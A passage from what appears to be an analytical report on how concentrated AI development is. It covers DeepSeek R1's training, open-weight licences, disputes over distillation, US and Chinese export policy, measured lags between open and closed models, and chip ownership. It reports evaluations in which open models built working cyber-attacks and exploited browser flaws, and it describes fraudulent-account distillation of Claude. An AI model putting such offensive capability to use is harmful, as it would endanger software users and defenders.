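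The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question many times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the right answers. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, DeepSeek did not have to train a second large model to provide one.

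R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It trained V3 on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed in material on other subjects and trained on the whole set of about 800,000 examples.
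4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, using other neural networks to judge whether answers were helpful and harmless.

Only the reasoning stages could rely on simple rules, since no program can check a letter of condolence against an answer key.

### The $5.6 million figure

When newspapers reported that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million, they were citing the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. A later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*, put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at a further $294,000.

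DeepSeek's report stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips, which DeepSeek counted as if it had rented them by the hour. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had invested more than $500 million in chips. The better comparison for a single run is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Dario Amodei wrote that month had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure, DeepSeek was several times cheaper than an American company had been the year before, which is impressive but far below the ratio in the headlines.

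Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors apparently reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, developers would buy fewer. But the big cloud companies raised their infrastructure spending in 2025 and again in 2026, and by October 2025 Nvidia was worth $5 trillion.

### Two readings of R1

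The diffusion camp's case is that a company outside the leading group reproduced one of the newest frontier abilities, explained how, and gave the result away. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, wrote that the event showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking America. He added that DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including Meta's, and that everyone could now benefit from DeepSeek's work.

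The centralization camp can answer that DeepSeek was not an ordinary outsider. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek also took less risk because o1 had already shown that long written reasoning worked. R1 is therefore good evidence that a well-funded company with an excellent team can catch up, but not that a university or a small country can.

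Amodei's more fundamental objection was that when training becomes more efficient, developers spend all the savings, and more, on better models. Anyone can copy GRPO, but a lab with ten times the chips can have its model attempt ten times as many problems. By this argument, publishing the method helped every developer but left their ranking unchanged, and may even have widened the gaps between them.

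Liang argued in the same interview that secrecy provides only a temporary moat and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. Open models continued to improve, as Liang expected, and the three leading companies stayed ahead by spending, as Amodei expected. R1 made people outside those companies less dependent on them. A hospital that wants a reasoning model on its own computers gains a great deal from R1 even if OpenAI has a better one.

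### What "open" leaves out

DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or all the code it had used. Within days the AI platform Hugging Face began a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts.

Such gaps are normal. In August 2026 Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires, an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. Lambert lists several fully open models, including the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code. These models are valuable to researchers, but the open-weight models that have alarmed Silicon Valley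 are not fully open.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that people need more than the weights to study and modify an AI system. This affects the distribution of power because outsiders with only the weights can adjust a finished model but cannot easily repeat the training to make its successor, so users still rely on the developer for the next generation. Without the training data, it is also harder to check a model for the kind of hidden loyalty that worries 80,000 Hours.

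Licences add further limits. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but some of the strongest recent releases do not:

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Main licence terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | Research only, on application |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Almost any use |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Almost any use |
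| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Firms that sell access to it need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | August 2026 | Security review for firms above $10 billion in revenue |

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence only two months before GLM-5.3. Google, by contrast, loosened its terms. The terms of its early Gemma models allowed it to restrict their use remotely, while Gemma 4 has an ordinary permissive licence. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of the custom licence conditions.

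The largest models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them requires the memory of 18 H100 chips, and running the model requires more. Most people who use K3 will therefore rent it from a host with a data centre. They can choose between hosts, though, whereas a closed model is available only from hosts its developer approves.

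### Who pays for open models

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Open Day* describes the model as the product of limited compute and credits new techniques with getting about 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. The company also published a technical report and some of its training software.

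American developers were also releasing open-weight models. The startup Thinking Machines released Inkling under a permissive licence the day before K3's announcement (Tunguz, 2026). Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data, and Meta now offers an open version of its Muse Spark model on terms similar to K3's. Even so, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models, so its figures leave out the enormous traffic that goes directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

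Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares Chinese developers, who give away models that are expensive to build, to the American internet companies that built huge audiences before looking for income. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, likewise describes openness as a way to gain users. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, does not settle whether Chinese companies prefer this strategy or adopted it because they lacked the compute to win with closed models. If they adopted it out of necessity, they could stop giving models away once they succeed.

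Developers have a financial motive to stop releasing open-weight models. Mozilla reports that open models handle about a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4% of the revenue. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the developers' long-term business prospects as uncertain and notes that Chinese government support has helped substantially but may not continue.

Some Chinese developers already keep their best models closed. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but it sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, only as a service. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 that summer but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Meta's new licence and Moonshot's both address the same problem, which is that a cloud company can host a free model and collect the fees its maker needs.

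### The dispute over distillation

Closed developers say that some of their open rivals' progress comes from copying. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Guo and colleagues deny deliberately training V3 on OpenAI's outputs but concede that the web pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI models.

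Anthropic made a larger accusation a year later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on use from China. Anthropic grants that distillation is a legitimate and common method, which laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to distilling another company's model without permission. The accusation may be true, but it is awkward coming from a company that agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

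The argument over who controls AI depends on how much open developers rely on distillation. If they need it, closed companies can slow the spread of capability by guarding their outputs. Anthropic is trying to do this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new safeguards from October 2026, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. If distillation is merely a convenience, such safeguards will cause open developers only some delay and expense.

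R1-Zero is evidence for the second view, because it learned to reason by having its answers to problems marked, not by studying another model's worked solutions. But it was built on V3, so it inherited whatever V3 had learned from OpenAI's answers on the web. The 16 million exchanges also suggest that distillation is of some use, given the effort they took. A reasonable guess is that distillation helps open developers follow quickly but does much less to help them lead, since a company that relied on it entirely would need someone else to build the better model first.

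### Washington's options

American officials have considered ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence before using their technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). After K3 appeared, the administration discussed milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials also considered making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models.

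The industry responded to this debate in July 2026 with an open letter, whose signers warned that restrictions would push more users towards Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. Their argument is strongest against rules for American open models. A ban on Chinese models would not push Americans towards them, though it might deprive American startups of the cheap models they build on.

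So far the open side has done fairly well. In August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing the most capable models before release, which exempts American open-weight models. Developers would voluntarily submit closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *White House AI review excludes American open-weight models* (2026), though officials may extend the tests to open models if these become much more capable. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. It is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

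Zhou found in mid-October that the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The pressure continued, however, and on 21 October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies in a statement carried by Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### Beijing's draft export controls

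Beijing has more direct power over the supply of open-weight models because most of the leading open developers are Chinese. Starting in June 2026, Chinese officials held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

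The draft that followed on 16 October was much closer to the mild end. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed to add 23 AI technologies to its list of those whose export it bans or restricts. The restricted category would include the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests, which Rong (2026) sets out in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*:

- The model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train.
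- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 meet the size criterion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but Rong places it in the world's top ten.

Two provisions protect open models. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it covers the closed ERNIE 5.0 but not the published weights of K3 and V4-Pro. In answers that CCTV News (2026) published with the draft, the ministry promises automatic licences for new releases, with approval almost as soon as a company applies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could also still use Chinese models through apps and websites.

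Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until a final version takes effect. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to state television, that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

The diffusion camp can point out that China could have closed its models and instead chose to make openness easy. No government can take back K3 or R1, but those models will age, and new releases still need a licence, even though approval is automatic. Officials now learn of a major release before it happens, and they could start refusing permission without building a new system. If they did, developers in other countries would still have Inkling, Nemotron and Muse Spark, along with every Chinese model they had already downloaded, but they would lose the source of most of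 the open models they now use.

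## How far open models trail closed ones

Open models make people less dependent on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only if they are good enough for the work people want done. Recent estimates of how far they trail closed models range from two to ten months, largely because analysts test different abilities and measure the lag in different ways.

### Putting models on one scale

No single test can measure how far open models lag over several years. The exams that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026, and most 2023 models would have scored near zero on the hard tests of 2026. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging the whole period by one fixed set of benchmarks.

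Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round the problem. The index combines more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

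score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the recorded scores. Because many models have scores on both older and newer tests, the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they share no test.

The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

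A single score per model averages over many tasks, so an average lag of a few months can include tasks on which open models lead and others on which they are hardly usable. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 ranked first in website-building when it came out, ahead of every closed model. But in a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

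### Counting the months

Once models are scored on the same scale, the lag can be measured by comparing dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind when it appeared. The lag then grew by a day every day until somebody released a better open model. Epoch AI allowed for this in its May 2026 study by repeating the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaging the results.

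The scores are uncertain. K2.6's true score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch therefore refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to open models, since one that loses in 94 of 100 resamples still counts as level. The average lag under it was four months. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months.

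### From a year to a few months

Epoch's three main studies found a lag of about a year in 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These figures do not form a proper series, because the 2024 study predated the index and compared models on individual benchmarks. The October 2025 figure is also an average since January 2023, so it includes the time when the earlier study had found a lag of a year. Most of the apparent fall from a year to three months must therefore come from the change of method.

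The rise to four months is also uncertain. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gap at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the newer figure.

The lag has also varied considerably around its average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to reach the level of GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 then matched the best closed model in July 2024, and by Epoch's measure there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index and finds that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026.

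The newest measurement comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. He counted from the day a closed model first reached a score to the day an open model's weights became public:

| Open-weight model | Release of weights | Date a closed model reached its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
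| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo, the best American open-weight model on that date, was almost six months behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the lag on this index would roughly double, so Beijing's licensing rules matter more than their mild terms suggest.

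### Benchmark scores and real ability

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much more useful, either by training it on similar questions or by failing to remove the benchmark's own questions from the training data. This is harder with a private benchmark, whose questions the testers keep to themselves. If open developers do this more than closed ones, an index built largely on public tests will make the lag look shorter than it is.

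*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, compared the lag on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, o1-preview, a closed model, crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and R1, an open one, crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. The lag came to four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both sets it was shortest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards.

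In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind leading American models, in an evaluation reproduced under the heading *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. Two of the evaluation's nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch's own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

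Private tests are also biased. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the developer, and faulty software on those servers can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access may have helped closed models on it. The true lag in general ability is probably longer than Epoch's four months, but the private results do not prove that it is ten.

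Open models have clearly become more useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Open models may have fallen further behind on private tests since January 2025 and still become far more useful, because they are now good enough for companies to give them real work.

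### The lag in hacking

Governments have a special interest in cybersecurity because the lag there is how long defenders have before anyone can download the hacking abilities of today's best closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. One of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The lag had shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

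That comparison used closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and the institute declined to predict whether open models would match them. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but never ran code of its choice on the target machine, the most serious outcome. The best closed models achieved this in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

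The next open model, GLM-5.3, went much further. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of free rivals, but Epoch's evidence is similar. In October, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch also had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and that the model turned them into working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

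An open model half a year behind the closed ones can be good enough for an attacker. The diffusion camp is right that such abilities spread quickly, but this is the kind of spread Amodei fears. Defenders can download the model too, but they have to find and close every gap, while an attacker needs only one.

### Months and ratios

How much a lag matters depends on how fast models are improving. The nonprofit METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Using METR's data, Mozilla found that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months and that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months.

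If the time horizon of closed models doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, the closed horizon is 2<sup>L/d</sup> times as long as the open one. Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, give a ratio of about 1.74. At that ratio, when the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of nearly seven hours.

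A constant lag gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. If progress sped up until the horizon doubled every two months, and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would become 2<sup>4.4/2</sup>, or about 4.6. The open model could then handle only 2.6 hours of work when the closed one handled 12 hours. To keep the ratio at 1.74, open developers would have to cut the lag to 1.6 months.

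scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the doubling time in software engineering at about four months, which would raise the ratio to 2.1. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was probably six months behind. He accepted that this was fewer months than before but added that "the months are denser now". Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested a shorter lag of three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating.

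Mozilla's data also give a reason to expect open models to catch up, because their horizon doubled every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. Open models start 0.8 of a doubling behind and, at those rates, gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month, so they would draw level in roughly eleven months. That forecast deserves little confidence, because Mozilla calls its calculation simplified and followers can improve very quickly while they copy known methods, then slow down as they approach the frontier. The lag on Epoch's broader index did not shrink in this way up to May 2026.

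### Whether a few months' lead is enough

The diffusion camp has the stronger argument for most ordinary uses. On Raschka's index, an open-weight model had matched by early November 2026 every score that closed models had reached by the start of September. A firm that wants to automate its bookkeeping can wait about two months. No closed lead in any of these studies has lasted much more than a year.

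The centralization camp worries about what the leader does while it is ahead. If recursive self-improvement were already turning a short head start into a long one, as 80,000 Hours fears, the capability gap ought to be widening. It has not obviously widened on the ECI, where it averaged about 7 points between 2023 and October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September. The private benchmarks do show a longer lag than in January 2025, but R1's arrival had made the lag unusually short that month, so the comparison exaggerates the increase. So far, the gap looks fairly steady.

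Like the rankings of the leading companies, though, these studies count a closed model only from its release. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before selling it, K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind what Anthropic's researchers had, not just two months behind what its customers had. Open developers also finish their models before publishing them, so the error is only the difference between the two delays. But closed developers have more reasons to wait. Epoch cites safety, commercial advantage and competition, and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview to selected organisations shows that a developer may hold back its best model for months. The published lag is therefore a fair guide to what customers can get, but a much weaker guide to how far ahead a laboratory is in its own research, which matters most if AI starts to improve itself.

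### The hardware to run them

The published lag also applies only to users who can run the best open model. Kimi K3 is far too large for the computers in most offices and nearly all homes. In September 2026 Mozilla compared the best models for different kinds of hardware, using an Artificial Analysis index on which the leading models scored in the 60s. The best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fitted on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Someone who will only use a model on their own computer may therefore have to wait several months longer than the published lag.

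Renting open models is much easier. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Hardware is still a problem for people who want to run open models themselves. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a major challenge, the most common answer. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this to poor tools rather than weak models, and only 17% of the developers complained about performance.

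## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Anyone who trains a model, or runs a large open one, needs data-centre chips. Five American companies own most of these chips. They rent many of them out, sometimes to direct competitors, so a list of owners is quite different from a list of users.

### Five owners

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta individually, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

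Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. It uses each supplier's reported revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips the supplier sold. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, and all of Huawei's to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers. Nvidia has said that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's investment spending.

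Epoch also corrects for bulk discounts. If big buyers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as a dollar spent at the average price. With a 50% market share and a 10% discount, the factor is about 1.06.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. It counts one of Google's seventh-generation chips as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion works best for training, because running a finished model often depends more on a chip's memory, which the unit doesn't measure.

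The five companies' exact share is uncertain, but its rise is better established. An earlier version of the calculation put the share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight points in under two years.

Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the figures for that quarter were not final, and other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January. But shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Google may not keep all of these, since Anthropic was planning to buy some.

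Customs records provide more recent figures by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. China received about 18% of the chips, but they were less powerful on average.

### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. The AI labs inside Google and Meta use their parent companies' chips but have to share them with other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

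Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column below divides these estimates by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's figure for the compute in operation, assuming chips enter use three months after sale.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
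|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38%. If chips instead take six months to go into use, only about 12 million were running, and the five used 51% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that they probably had less than half, and the newer estimates support that, but only narrowly.

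The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch used Nvidia's sales records to convert that figure into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate for Anthropic depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors how much power it thought Anthropic had.

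Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for biology and robotics. This supports the diffusion camp, since it means the companies with the best-known models had not gained control of the supply.

Their share is growing, however. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and both growth rates continued, their combined share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% after five.

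Newer figures suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were still gaining share of AI computing power in 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Because a dollar buys more compute each year, the two companies' compute is probably growing even faster than their spending.

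Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. In the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's summary of his reasoning, the world adds 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and the two companies are taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, recent additions soon provide more compute than everything installed before. But taking half of new capacity could only bring the companies' share of the total close to half, never above it, so Patel's forecast requires their share of new capacity to keep rising in 2028.

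Epoch expected total investment in AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading developers use most of the available compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry more than doubles its investment every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI itself sharply accelerated economic growth.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. Ten companies with 10% each score 10 × 10<sup>2</sup> = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup> = 10,000.

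Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the score by more than 100 points. They generally call a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated.

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's figures for each hyperscaler. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they give:

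| Owner | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | 25 |

These squares add up to 1,222. CoreWeave and xAI, the largest of the other identified owners, bring the total to about 1,250, and the rest are too small to change it much. Ownership of AI compute is therefore moderately concentrated by current American standards. It would have counted as unconcentrated under the guidelines that applied until 2023, when the threshold for moderate concentration was 1,500.

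The result is very different for chip designers. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the total, and that Google's own chips provided almost 20%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,600.

Even that may understate Nvidia's position, because Google and Amazon had kept nearly all of their chips for their own data centres, so startups could not buy them. If those chips are excluded, Nvidia's share rises above 80%. A share of 83%, a figure sometimes reported for its sales, contributes about 6,900 points by itself.

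How concentrated users look also depends on how the market is defined. If it includes all operating compute, the five developers add only about 325 points to the HHI. But the chips that rank Instagram posts matter little to someone choosing a frontier model. If the market includes only the compute that the five developers use, OpenAI has 28% of it and the HHI is about 2,200, well into the highly concentrated range.

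The two camps can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same research group's figures. The owners' index is the relevant one for a company that wants to rent a few hundred chips, and such a company can choose among several large suppliers and dozens of small ones. A company that wants to build its own data centre has much less choice, and the designers' index matters more to it.

The HHI also treats Google and Microsoft as independent, which makes sense for prices, but they are less independent when the American government gives an order. Applying the formula to countries instead of companies gives about 5,300 from the American and Chinese shares of compute since 2022 alone. Merger guidelines don't cover concentration by country, but this figure comes closer to measuring what worries other governments. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), people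 in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries control most of the infrastructure.

### Control over supply

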